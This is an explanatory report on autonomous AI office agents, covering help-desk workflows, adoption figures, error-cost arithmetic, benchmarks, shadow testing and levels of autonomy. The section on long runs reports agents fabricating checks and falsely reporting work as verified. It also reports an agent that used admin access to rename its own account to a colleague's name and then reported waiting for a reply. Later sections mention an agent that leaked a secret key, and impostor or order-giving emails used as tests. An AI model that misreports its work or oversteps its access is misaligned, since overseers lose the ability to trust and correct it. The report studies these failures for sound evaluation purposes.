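# AI agents as autonomous office workers: levels of autonomy and human oversight

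## What an office agent does before staff log in

An office agent is software built on a language model that works on a task over several steps and acts in a company's systems. It can read a request, look up an account, change a record and reply to the person who asked. The language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, is the same kind that runs a chat assistant. An agent differs in the program around the model, which lets the model call other software and returns the results to it, so each step can depend on the last. An agent can work at any hour, so it can get through a queue of requests overnight while its supervisor, the person responsible for watching, approving or correcting it, is asleep.

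Office agents differ from two older kinds of software, chatbots and scripted automation. A chatbot only answers questions, so an employee who asks it how to get back into a locked account gets instructions and has to carry them out. Scripted automation, which vendors sell as robotic process automation, can act, but it follows steps that somebody wrote beforehand. If a form is marked "password reset", the script sends a reset link, and if a ticket does not fit the form, the script stops or does the wrong thing. An office agent starts with a goal and a set of tools, and its model picks each step based on the result of the last one. This means it can cope with a ticket that nobody foresaw, but also that nobody can read its steps in advance, as they can with a script.

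Commercial products blur these distinctions, and surveys draw them differently. McKinsey's yearly survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), covered systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", which is close to the definition above. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of 30 widely deployed agents, including business agents, uses "autonomy" only to mean automation without a human in the loop, not to imply that the software has a will of its own.

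### An invented help desk and one of its tickets

A hypothetical company sells software subscriptions and runs a single help desk for staff and customers. The desk receives 200 tickets between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m.

| Kind of ticket (invented) | Number | What the agent would usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Password resets and locked accounts | 90 | Check who is asking, then unlock the account or send a reset link |
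| Access requests | 60 | Compare the request with the person's role, then grant it or pass it on |
| Refund queries | 42 | Find the order and the refund policy, then answer or pay |
| Unusual cases | 8 | No usual course |

Unusual cases might include a manager who wants to open the mailbox of a colleague who left last week, or a customer who disputes a charge that isn't in the records.

At 02:14 one of the 90 tickets arrives by email. A saleswoman travelling in Singapore writes that she cannot log in and has a client meeting in an hour. Her email starts the agent's run, though some agents start on a timetable instead. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with the teams behind 20 working systems, 15 of which could run without anyone waiting for an immediate reply, a few in hourly or overnight batches. A supervisor checking the queue now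 would see a new line with a time, a sender and the agent as assignee.

The program then collects the text of the email, the saleswoman's account record, the list of recent failed logins and perhaps a help article on locked accounts, and puts them into the model's input. The agent also triages requests, sorting them by type, urgency and the team that should handle them. In the demonstration scenario of Microsoft's *Using AI Agents for IT support*, the agent fetches a customer's details from a database, opens the ticket and sets its type, team and priority based on past tickets. A supervisor can use a log to check which records the agent retrieved, but cannot easily tell from it which record was missing. For example, if the security team froze this account on purpose and recorded that somewhere the agent does not look, the ticket resembles any other lockout.

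The model then chooses a tool from a list that the program has supplied, which gives each tool's name, description and required values. The model writes a short structured request, in effect "unlock account, employee 4471", and the program turns it into a real command, so the model does not act on the account system directly. The supervisor can see the tool, the values and often a sentence of explanation. Because the same model also wrote the explanation, the command deserves more weight than the stated reasons.

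The company can require a check before the command runs. An approval request pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses one proposed action. An automated check leaves that decision to a rule or a second model. Waiting for approval at 02:14 would keep the saleswoman locked out until somebody woke up, so suppose this company has a rule that allows unlocks. The account system then carries out the command under the agent's own login and records it in its own log. The supervisor can compare that entry with the record from the agent's program.

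The agent queries the account again and finds that it is active. This confirms that the unlock took effect, but not that the email came from the saleswoman. A supervisor who reads only the returned status sees a success whether or not she sent it.

Last, the agent writes a closing note, notifies the saleswoman and marks the ticket as solved. If it instead escalates, meaning it hands a case or a decision to a person, the supervisor finds the ticket in a human queue with any account of the case the agent has attached. The software company ServiceNow sells an agent that works in much the same order. CX Today's *ServiceNow Launches AI That Resolves Tickets 99% Faster Than Human Agents* lists diagnosing the problem, fixing it, notifying the employee, updating the knowledge base and handing off anything outside the agent's authority.

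ServiceNow has also publicly demonstrated an agent diagnosing why a worker could not log in to a virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection into a company's systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow debuts Autonomous Workforce, EmployeeWorks automation tools* (2026). TechTarget's *ServiceNow touts AI governance for its Autonomous Workforce* reports that the steps appeared one by one in the workspace the service desk manager already uses for human staff, next to a card listing the tasks the agent may take on. The customer sets the thresholds for escalation. If the agent escalates often, the product flags the pattern and recommends remedies, and the manager can rewrite the help articles the agent relies on. The company also told TechTarget that the manager can intervene in a run at any time, but this is of little use when no manager is there.

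Two analysts in the same article doubted the inputs more than the controls. Will McKeon-White of Forrester wanted to see how the agent handles bad information, and Keith Kirkpatrick of Futurum Group pointed out that many companies have never cleaned up their documentation across the whole organisation. Both concerns apply to the reading step, where a wrong help article misleads the model before it has chosen anything.

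The saleswoman's ticket took about eight steps. Short runs were the norm among working agents in 2025. Pan and colleagues surveyed 86 deployed systems and found that 68% carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened. But agents limited to short runs can still do a lot of unattended work. At eight steps a ticket, the invented help desk's agent carries out 1,600 steps in a night.

A human is "in the loop" if the process waits for a person to act, and "on the loop" if the process continues while a person watches and can step in. People use these terms loosely. Tinkoff and colleagues gave "human validation to ensure accuracy" as their example of a human in the loop, but that could also describe someone who checks the output afterwards. A company can set the autonomy level, meaning how much the agent may do before a person must act, separately for each kind of action. In the invented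 night, nobody is in or on the loop for a password unlock.

### How far companies have deployed such agents

The largest claims come from ServiceNow, whose software many big organisations use to run their help desks. On 26 February 2026, it launched a family of agents called Autonomous Workforce, starting with a Level 1 Service Desk AI Specialist. "Level 1" is the industry's term for front-line support that handles simple requests. The company's release (ServiceNow, 2026) says that in its own operations the family handles more than 90% of employees' IT requests, and that "early results" show the Level 1 agent resolving its assigned cases 99% faster than human staff. TechTarget combines the two claims, implying that the agents handle 90% of all requests 99% faster, which is more than ServiceNow claimed.

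The release gives no sample, period or definition for either figure. The second depends heavily on whether it counts time spent waiting. If a ticket used to wait five hours in a queue and the agent closes it in three minutes, the agent is 99% faster, but nearly all of the gain comes from removing the wait. The release also omits the share of cases that the agent closed correctly, which a supervisor would most want to know.

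In a second release, on 5 May 2026, ServiceNow (2026) made the Level 1 agent available to customers and extended the family to human resources, finance, legal work, procurement and customer service, including invoice disputes. It reported that 91% of cases across its customer base were resolved "without reassignment", a measure that appears to include cases the agent closed wrongly and nobody reopened. Customers' figures also need careful reading. Docusign's 90% is a goal. The City of Raleigh's chief information officer spoke in February of software "resolving 98% of initial touchpoints" by routing requests to the right place, and in May of a 98% "deflection rate". Somebody still has to solve a request after it is routed. *ServiceNow just unveiled an AI workforce that can run your entire company* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article that discloses a partnership between the magazine and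 ServiceNow, left open whether the agents would deliver at the scale the company projects.

In a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues in May and June 2026, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The shares for individual departments are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* breaks down the same survey and gives 12% for IT, where help desks usually sit, 11% for knowledge management and 3% for manufacturing. The survey also found that 37% of respondents attribute some effect on earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same as in 2025. That question covers all kinds of AI, so it doesn't show the effect of agents in particular.

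The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 501 American business leaders between April and June 2026. According to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), 42% of companies were testing small numbers of agents, 43% were expanding their use, and 15% had several agents working together at full scale. Many in that last group had put them on low-risk work with a low return.

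Two reports from late 2026 give very different figures for how many companies let AI act without human approval. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies say their AI can act within set rules without routine review, or can finish whole processes with no human approval. *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* ("Only 10% of companies allow AI agents to make decisions without human involvement"), from the Russian-language outlet Sostav, reports a Tata Consultancy Services survey of more than 1,300 leaders that puts the share at a tenth. The questions differ enough to explain most of the gap. The first survey covers five categories of AI, including robotic process automation, which scored 56% and has never needed approval for each step. The second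 asks whether agents may decide in several business functions at once. An organisation that lets an agent reset passwords at night, and nothing else, could truthfully answer yes to the first survey and no to the second.

Organisations may be growing more cautious about letting agents act without human approval, at least in software work. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on monthly surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% already let some changes to live systems through on automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, the share was 56%. The 19-point drop may partly reflect a different set of respondents, and software changes differ from office tickets, but it is a reason not to assume that organisations will only give agents more permission over time.

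Official figures are lower, though most of them cover AI in general. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on US Census Bureau data for November 2025 to January 2026, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, and that 66% of users relied on it only to augment tasks. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census Bureau's 18% with 78% from another survey, which weights firms by number of employees. Weighting explains only part of the gap, because the Census figure rises only to 32% when weighted the same way. Differences in who responds probably explain some of the rest, since the UK's national statistics office, ONS, notes that surveys of senior executives tend to produce higher estimates. ONS itself estimates that about 35% of British businesses with ten or more staff used AI in June 2026, and only 10% of those report extensive use.

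One official survey covered agents specifically, though it is old for this field. Technopolis Group and IFF Research carried out *AI Adoption Research* for the British government's department for science and technology (DSIT), with interviewers telephoning 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. *AI Adoption Research* reports that 16% used any AI and that agents were the least used type.

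The study by Pan and colleagues remains the most informative of these on supervision, because it asked the builders of agents how their systems run. It dates from April to November 2025, leans towards teams in the researchers' own networks, and does not claim to estimate how common any practice is. Just over half of the systems' users were the organisation's own employees. Builders said they often start inside the company because errors do less harm there and people are at hand to oversee the work. Even in systems for outside users, a human expert typically made the final check on the output. ServiceNow's phrase "without human intervention" describes a different arrangement, and independent evidence does not yet show how many offices have adopted it.

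### The supervisor's morning

When an agent works before staff log in, the supervisor's job changes. In an invented example, a help desk supervisor logs in at eight o'clock and finds that the agent has closed 186 tickets and escalated 14. Eight cases were unusual, and the agent closed three of them because it mistook them for ordinary ones. The supervisor has the agent's handover report on its unattended work and the underlying logs. Reading every closed ticket at two minutes each would take over six hours, about as long as doing some of the work would have taken.

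Staff who used to unlock accounts by hand knew about each case because they had handled it. The supervisor has to build that knowledge from records. Automation researchers call it situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, makes this harder when 186 closing notes all record success. A company could send more decisions to people before the agent acts, but they would then develop approval fatigue, checking requests less carefully as more pile up.

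In a survey reported by Help Net Security, 45% of managers believe that their people use AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability, and 37% say that AI has confused who owns a decision. These figures reflect managers' beliefs about colleagues, not measurements. Confusion over ownership matters because a log cannot replace the person responsible for a decision. If the 02:14 email did not come from the saleswoman, a stranger has had access to her account for nearly six hours, and the person responsible was asleep when the ticket was marked as solved.

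## Choosing the tasks and testing the agent on them

Before a company hands a task to an office agent, it needs to estimate how often the agent will make a mistake, how much each mistake will cost, how soon someone would notice, whether anyone could undo the damage, and how much it costs to check the work. Multiplying the error rate by the average cost of an error gives the expected loss per case. An agent that makes a mistake in one case out of 100, at an average cost of $50, loses an average of 50 cents per case.

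### A password reset compared with a refund

Suppose the agent in the invented help desk mishandles 1% of password resets, and each mistake costs $15 in staff time because the employee has to call someone in the morning. The expected loss is 15 cents per reset. If the agent also overpays 3% of refunds by $80 each, the expected loss is $2.40 per refund. On these figures, a refund looks sixteen times as risky as a reset, so a cautious company would hand over the resets first.

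This calculation leaves out the most expensive error, which is letting a stranger into an employee's account. If the agent does this once in 5,000 resets, and a break-in costs $20,000 on average, that adds $4 to the expected loss per reset, which now exceeds the refund's. When a task can go wrong in several ways, the supervisor should multiply the rate of each kind of error by its cost and add up the results. The total is still an average. A large company can treat an occasional $20,000 loss as a $4 charge on every reset, but a small one may not survive it.

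The harm an error does also depends on when somebody notices it. A failed reset comes to light within minutes because the employee still can't log in, but a customer who receives $80 too much may never mention it. Delay is worst when the agent has misunderstood a rule, since it can repeat the mistake on all 42 refund queries before the supervisor logs in. Some errors do little harm even when noticed late, because staff can reverse them. A ticket's priority, for example, takes a few seconds to correct. Sending a confidential file to a stranger can't be undone once the stranger has read it.

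At $30 an hour, a two-minute check by a person costs $1, which is more than the 15 cents that ordinary reset errors cost. For refunds, a $1 check pays for itself only if the reviewer catches more than about 42% of the errors. The company should also compare the agent with its own staff. If staff currently get 4% of refunds wrong and their errors cost the same on average, an agent that gets 3% wrong is an improvement even without checks.

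### Success on one step, on a whole task and on every try

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task without an error about 36% of the time (0.95^20), if the errors are independent and the agent repairs none of them. For an eight-step ticket like the saleswoman's, the figure is 66%. To handle 99% of such tickets without an error, the agent would have to get 99.87% of its steps right.

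Neither assumption quite holds. Agents repair some errors, for example when a system rejects a badly formed command and the agent tries again. Errors also cluster. If the agent opens the wrong customer's record at step two, its later steps are likely to be wrong too, so a given number of wrong steps causes fewer failed tickets than the formula predicts. The formula explains why an agent can score well per step and poorly per task, but a company that wants to know its own error rate has to count how many whole tickets the agent gets wrong.

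An agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k independent tries at a task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeds in c out of n trials of one task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n.

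For example, suppose a tester runs one refund ticket ten times and the agent gets it right eight times. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten trials, and 56 of them include only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. A different measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Here pass@3 is 100%, because only two trials failed. Programmers use pass@k because they can generate several versions of a program, test them and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit a help desk, which can't pay a refund three times and keep the best attempt.

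Yao and colleagues tested agents on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models and now long out of date, succeeded on about 61% of the shop's tasks on one try. Its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on a task eight times in a row, was only about 25%. If the agent had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The higher actual figure means that it was dependable on some tasks and failed consistently or unpredictably on others.

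Repeated trials of the same tasks help a company choose what to hand over, because they show whether the agent fails on particular kinds of request or occasionally on all of them. Each real ticket arrives once, so the average nightly loss depends on the success rate on a single try. But a 90% success rate could mean that the agent always handles nine kinds of request correctly and always fails on a tenth, which the company can then keep for its staff. It could also mean that the agent fails one time in ten on every kind, in which case no choice of tasks will help.

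Newer models still succeed inconsistently, at least in programming. TestingCatalog's *Scale Labs debuts new Refactoring Leaderboard* reports that when the testing company Scale Labs gave models the same coding task three times, they were two to three times as likely to succeed at least once as to succeed every time. The gap between these rates could well be different in office work.

### Where errors enter a long run

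Errors in long runs tend to start early and become visible late. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs from public collections, in which teams of agents mostly answered research questions. They looked for the earliest error in each run that led to the final failure, and its median position was 18% of the way through. In 40 runs that error was a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in 25 an agent had made something up, such as a fact or a check it never carried out.

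In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. Sometimes an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the same false belief.

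An AI model, Claude, assigned the labels behind these figures, and the researchers had no people label the same runs by the same rules. They did compare the results with existing human labels that mark the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. The sample also contains only failures, so it leaves out any agent that noticed contrary evidence, corrected itself and succeeded. The study therefore can't show how often agents ignore such evidence in general. And in 92 runs no agent touched a system that others share, although office agents use such systems all the time.

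Wang and colleagues also retell a run that is closer to office work, from a test in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find program code, and then start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question to somebody else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The account still had the wrong name when the run ended.

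A supervisor who reads only the end of that log would see an agent waiting for a colleague. The useful part is near the beginning, where the agent decided whom to ask and how. In a ticket's log from the invented help desk, the useful part is where the agent decides who sent the email and what that person is entitled to.

### Current results on office-type tasks

OSWorld 2.0, which a group led by XLANG Lab released in June 2026, is the closest public test to long office work on a computer. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours (*OSWorld 2.0*, 2026). In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must read the company's instructions, find the amounts in receipts, match them with emails and bank records, and get the employee's details from an earlier claim. It must also deal with an email that arrives halfway through and ask the user about an inconsistency. The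 graders compare the final state of the files and systems with about 27 checkpoints per task.

The best agent in the launch tests, built on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and averaged 54.8% with partial credit. For unsupervised work, the lower figure matters more, because someone has to find what is missing from a task that is three-quarters right. Each attempt cost about $72, so each fully completed task cost roughly $350. The same model scored 83.5% on a revised version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes.

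The agents completed a smaller share of the longer tasks. Two of the leading models completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of the models compared completed any that take more than 163 minutes. The agents could mostly operate the software. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check the result. None of the models spent more than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing errors.

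Some agents did damage while carrying out their tasks. One uploaded a software project as instructed but also published a secret access key in one of the files. A test that checked only whether the project had been uploaded would have missed this. A company testing its own agent should therefore check everything the agent changed, including things nobody asked it to touch.

Later results on OSWorld 2.0 are often not comparable with the scores published at launch. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, let its agent use text commands as well as the screen, while most of the official baselines use only the screen. It also used a different model to simulate the user. A higher score might therefore come from the agent, the tools or the simulated user. Comparing one team's partial-credit score with another's full-completion rate would be even more misleading.

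*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers larger pieces of work. It contains 240 freelance projects, each with the client's instructions, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects.

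The rate has risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Scale Labs' current leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%. Those two differ by only one project out of 240, which is no reason to choose one model over the other.

A help desk could learn little from even a much higher score. Many of the projects are in design, video or architecture, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to people. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They argued that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole jobs. Help desk tasks are often less well defined, for example when a customer asks for a refund without giving the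 order number.

How long a task takes people doesn't reliably predict whether an agent can do it. On OSWorld 2.0, agents succeeded less often as human working time rose, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline among the freelance projects in the index. Agents failed at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some coding that would take a person hours. A company therefore can't assume that the tasks its staff finish fastest are safe to give an agent.

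Agents' Last Exam is a third test of professional work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a full set of more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional subfields, with automatic graders that compare the files an agent produces with hidden reference answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on the 122 public tasks, with a pass rate of 45.9%, according to the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*. That is more than double the best rates on the other two tests, but the tasks, tools and graders all differ, so the gap is not reliable evidence of which kind of work is easier.

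Tau-bench remains in use for customer service and now also covers telephone support, where the agent has to guide the customer through some of the steps. The grader compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent can still pass if it breaks the shop's policy by returning an item without the customer's confirmation. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the test for Japanese, notes that even after revisions some tasks have no solution or no single correct answer, and that the way of combining scores overrates some models. A supplier's tau-bench score is therefore weak evidence about a particular help desk, which has its own policies and customers.

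### Testing on the company's own cases

A shadow run provides that evidence. The agent works on real cases and proposes actions, but carries none of them out. In the invented help desk, the company gives the agent copies of incoming tickets and permission to read the usual records. The agent writes down what it would do with each ticket, while the staff handle the same tickets as usual without seeing its proposals. Afterwards, someone compares the proposals with what the staff did.

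When the agent and the staff handle a ticket differently, the agent may be wrong, the staff may be wrong, or both approaches may be acceptable. Somebody who knows the policy should decide the disputed cases, preferably without knowing which answer came from the agent, and record what the consequences of each error would have been. The reviewer should also check a sample of the matching answers, because the agent and the staff may have relied on the same outdated help article.

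The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI model to mark work on the Remote Labor Index, after adjusting this automated judge to match human verdicts on earlier models. On two newer models, the judge's success rates were 17.9% and 18.8%, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% from human markers. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. An automated judge may therefore help a company choose between two versions of an agent, but it could badly understate the error rate of either. Help desk tickets are easier to mark than architectural drawings, so the bias may be smaller for tickets, but the company can only find out by having people mark a sample.

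The number of test cases a company needs depends on the error rate it can accept. If an agent's true error rate were 1%, its chance of completing 300 cases without an error would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A test of 300 cases with no errors therefore rules out error rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. When a test has no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives this upper limit approximately, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. One error in 300 cases raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

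This limit applies to the whole mix of tickets. If the 300 tickets have the same mix as the invented night, a perfect result is much weaker evidence about each kind of ticket.

| Kind of ticket (invented) | Cases among 300 | Highest error rate still plausible after no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Password resets and locked accounts | 135 | 2.2% |
| Access requests | 90 | 3.3% |
| Refund queries | 63 | 4.6% |
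| Unusual cases | 12 | 22% |

A company that wants a 1% limit for refunds needs 300 refund cases, which this help desk can collect in a little over a week. Collecting 300 unusual cases would take more than five weeks, and they would differ too much from one another to test as a single task, so it makes more sense to have the agent escalate them.

The cases also have to be representative. A test run in a quiet week, with only English tickets, or without the end-of-month refunds sets an upper limit on the error rate only for those conditions. The company has to restart the count if it changes the model, the agent's instructions or the help articles it reads, because the old results came from a different system.

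A shadow run also doesn't test how the agent deals with the consequences of its actions, because the agent never carries out the first one. If it tries to ask the customer for an order number, for example, it gets no reply, and the test ends at the point where many of the difficulties in OSWorld 2.0 begin. The company can test the rest of the conversation in a copy of its systems, with employees playing the customers. It can then let the agent handle a small number of real tickets while somebody watches.

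Neither method is likely to reveal an error as rare as letting a stranger into an account once in 5,000 resets, because a run of 300 resets would contain it only about 6% of the time. For rare and costly cases, the company has to write the tests itself. The rate would be one in 5,000 if, for example, one reset request in 1,000 came from an impostor and the agent was fooled by one impostor in five. Waiting for enough real impostors to test the agent would take years, but the company can write 300 fake requests in a few days, varying the excuse, the sender's address and the time of day. If the agent refuses all of them, its failure rate on this kind of request is probably below 1%, which would bring the overall rate below one in 100,000 and cut the expected loss per reset from $4 to less than 20 cents. These estimates hold only if the tests cover the tricks that real impostors use, so the company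 should add every new trick it hears about.

The same approach works for other dangerous cases, such as an account that the security team has frozen, a manager who wants access to a former colleague's mailbox, or an email written to give the agent orders. These tests should stay separate from the shadow run. If a company adds ten impostors to 300 ordinary tickets and reports one success rate, an agent that lets in every impostor can still score about 97%.

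### Klarna's customer service

The payments company Klarna shows how good averages can coexist with a loss of quality. In a February 2024 press release, it said its AI assistant, developed with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It also said customers were as satisfied as with human staff, repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and the average time to resolve a problem had dropped from 11 minutes to under two.

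In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when it organised its customer service, and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again, in a pilot with remote workers on flexible hours, so that customers could always reach a person.

The 2024 figures don't rule out such a problem. Equal satisfaction indicates equally good service only if the assistant and the staff handle equally difficult chats, but an assistant that passes on what it can't solve leaves the staff with the harder ones. An average over 2.3 million conversations can also hide a small group of customers with serious payment problems who badly needed a person.

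Klarna kept the assistant and described the human service as an addition to it, though headlines often presented the change as a retreat from AI. In November 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, more than it had claimed at the start.

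## Setting the level of autonomy for each action

A company learns from its tests how often its agent gets each kind of ticket right, but it still has to decide how much the agent may do with a ticket before a person must act. Engineers faced this decision decades before language models existed, and their scales of autonomy are still useful for describing what an office agent may do.

### The older scales

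In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten ways to divide a task between a person and a computer. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated these ten levels, which are roughly as follows.

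| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
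| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

An action is at level 5 if the agent requests approval for it. In the invented help desk, the account unlock at 02:14 is at level 7 if the morning's handover report lists it, and at level 8 if the supervisor has to open the log to find it. The agent does the same work either way, but at level 8 an unlock for a stranger could go unnoticed for weeks.

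Level 6 is a compromise between asking and acting in which silence counts as consent. If the agent announces a refund at 3 a.m. and pays it unless somebody objects within 30 minutes, the refund will go through unreviewed because everyone who could object is asleep.

A single scale also combines several kinds of work. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and graded each from low to high automation. For a refund query, an agent might find the payment records and compare them with the policy by itself, then recommend an amount and leave the payment to a member of staff. Automation is then high for gathering and analysing, moderate for choosing and low for carrying out.

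Fully automating the gathering of information carries risks even when a person makes the final choice and reading a record changes nothing. The records may be confidential. Pan and colleagues found that 69% of the deployed agents they surveyed retrieve confidential data. The person also relies on what the agent has found. If a colleague already refunded the customer by phone and the agent missed the note about it, the reviewer sees a claim that looks valid and approves a second payment.

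Parasuraman and colleagues recommended judging a level of automation first by how it affects people's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its actions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels as a way to keep people involved, whereas designers had traditionally given each task entirely to either the person or the machine.

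Such scales are doubtful predictors of people's behaviour. In a reply to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may not describe what people do when they run complex systems. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. A company can use the levels to state its decision precisely, but not to predict how its staff will cope with it.

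### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale for agents built on language models. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers designed an agent to act without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the role the user still has.

| User's role | Who plans | Who decides | When the person is involved | What control remains |
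|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The person | The person | Throughout; the agent helps on request | Full control of the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Each for their own share of the work | Often, with either side starting the exchange | Editing the plan and the agent's work, or taking over |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, with feedback from the person | Mostly the agent, after asking for advice | When the agent wants knowledge or preferences | Pausing the agent and requesting changes, but perhaps not taking over |
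| 4. Approver | The agent | The agent, except on consequential actions | When the agent is stuck, needs a password or needs approval | Choosing beforehand which actions need approval, then allowing or refusing them |
| 5. Observer | The agent | The agent | Never | Reading the log and switching the agent off |

Suppose a customer of the invented help desk writes that she has paid twice for one subscription. As an operator, a member of staff works through the ticket and asks the agent to summarise the refund policy. As a collaborator, the staff member phones the customer while the agent searches the payment records, and either can take over the other's work. As a consultant, the staff member answers the agent's question about whether the company counts a payment made on the renewal date as a duplicate, and the agent handles the rest of the case. As an approver, the staff member accepts or rejects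 the $40 refund the agent proposes. As an observer, the staff member can read about the refund after the agent has paid it.

Consultants and approvers both answer the agent's questions, but a consultant can add something that the agent doesn't know. In Feng and colleagues' running example, an agent writing a research report may ask a consultant what the report should contain, but it shows an approver a format it has already picked. If refunds go wrong because the policy is unclear, asking someone who knows the policy an open question is likely to help more than giving them an "approve" button.

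At the observer level, the user can only shut the agent down, and can't correct it or send it new instructions. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a better case for it in closed test environments, or where human intervention demonstrably makes the result worse.

By this definition, an agent that unlocks accounts all night but pauses before every refund works with an approver, and so does an agent that pauses once a month. The two agents differ only in which actions need approval, and the level's name doesn't include that information.

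The term "user" also needs a careful definition in an office. Feng and colleagues use it to mean whoever makes the initial request, which suits an assistant that works for one person. At a help desk, that is the person who writes the ticket, but the supervisor is responsible for the result. If the company lets whoever writes a ticket approve the agent's actions, an impostor can approve the password reset he requested.

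### Autonomy and capability

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak agent run alone on a simple, well-defined task. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator and works through sums all day without supervision has high autonomy and little agency. An office agent that can only label tickets also has little agency, so a company can reasonably leave it unsupervised for longer than an agent that can move money.

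So a better model is not by itself a reason for a buyer to remove approvals. Limiting a capable agent's autonomy takes some staff time, but letting an incapable agent act alone is riskier because the company has to deal with its errors.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose shows how hard it is to separate an agent's autonomy from its capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, a person answers its approval requests, then gives advice, and becomes more involved in each round until the agent passes. The agent's level depends on the least involvement with which it passed. An agent built to run alone could therefore end up at level 2 simply because its model is weak. A company could use this test to judge how much help the agent needs, but the result would partly measure capability.

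Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that set the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent acts at a given level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run private tests and issue the certificate if the agent behaved as described. Other developers and agents could then read the certificate. The developer would have to renew it after any change to the agent's model, tools or surroundings, with a faster procedure for minor changes.

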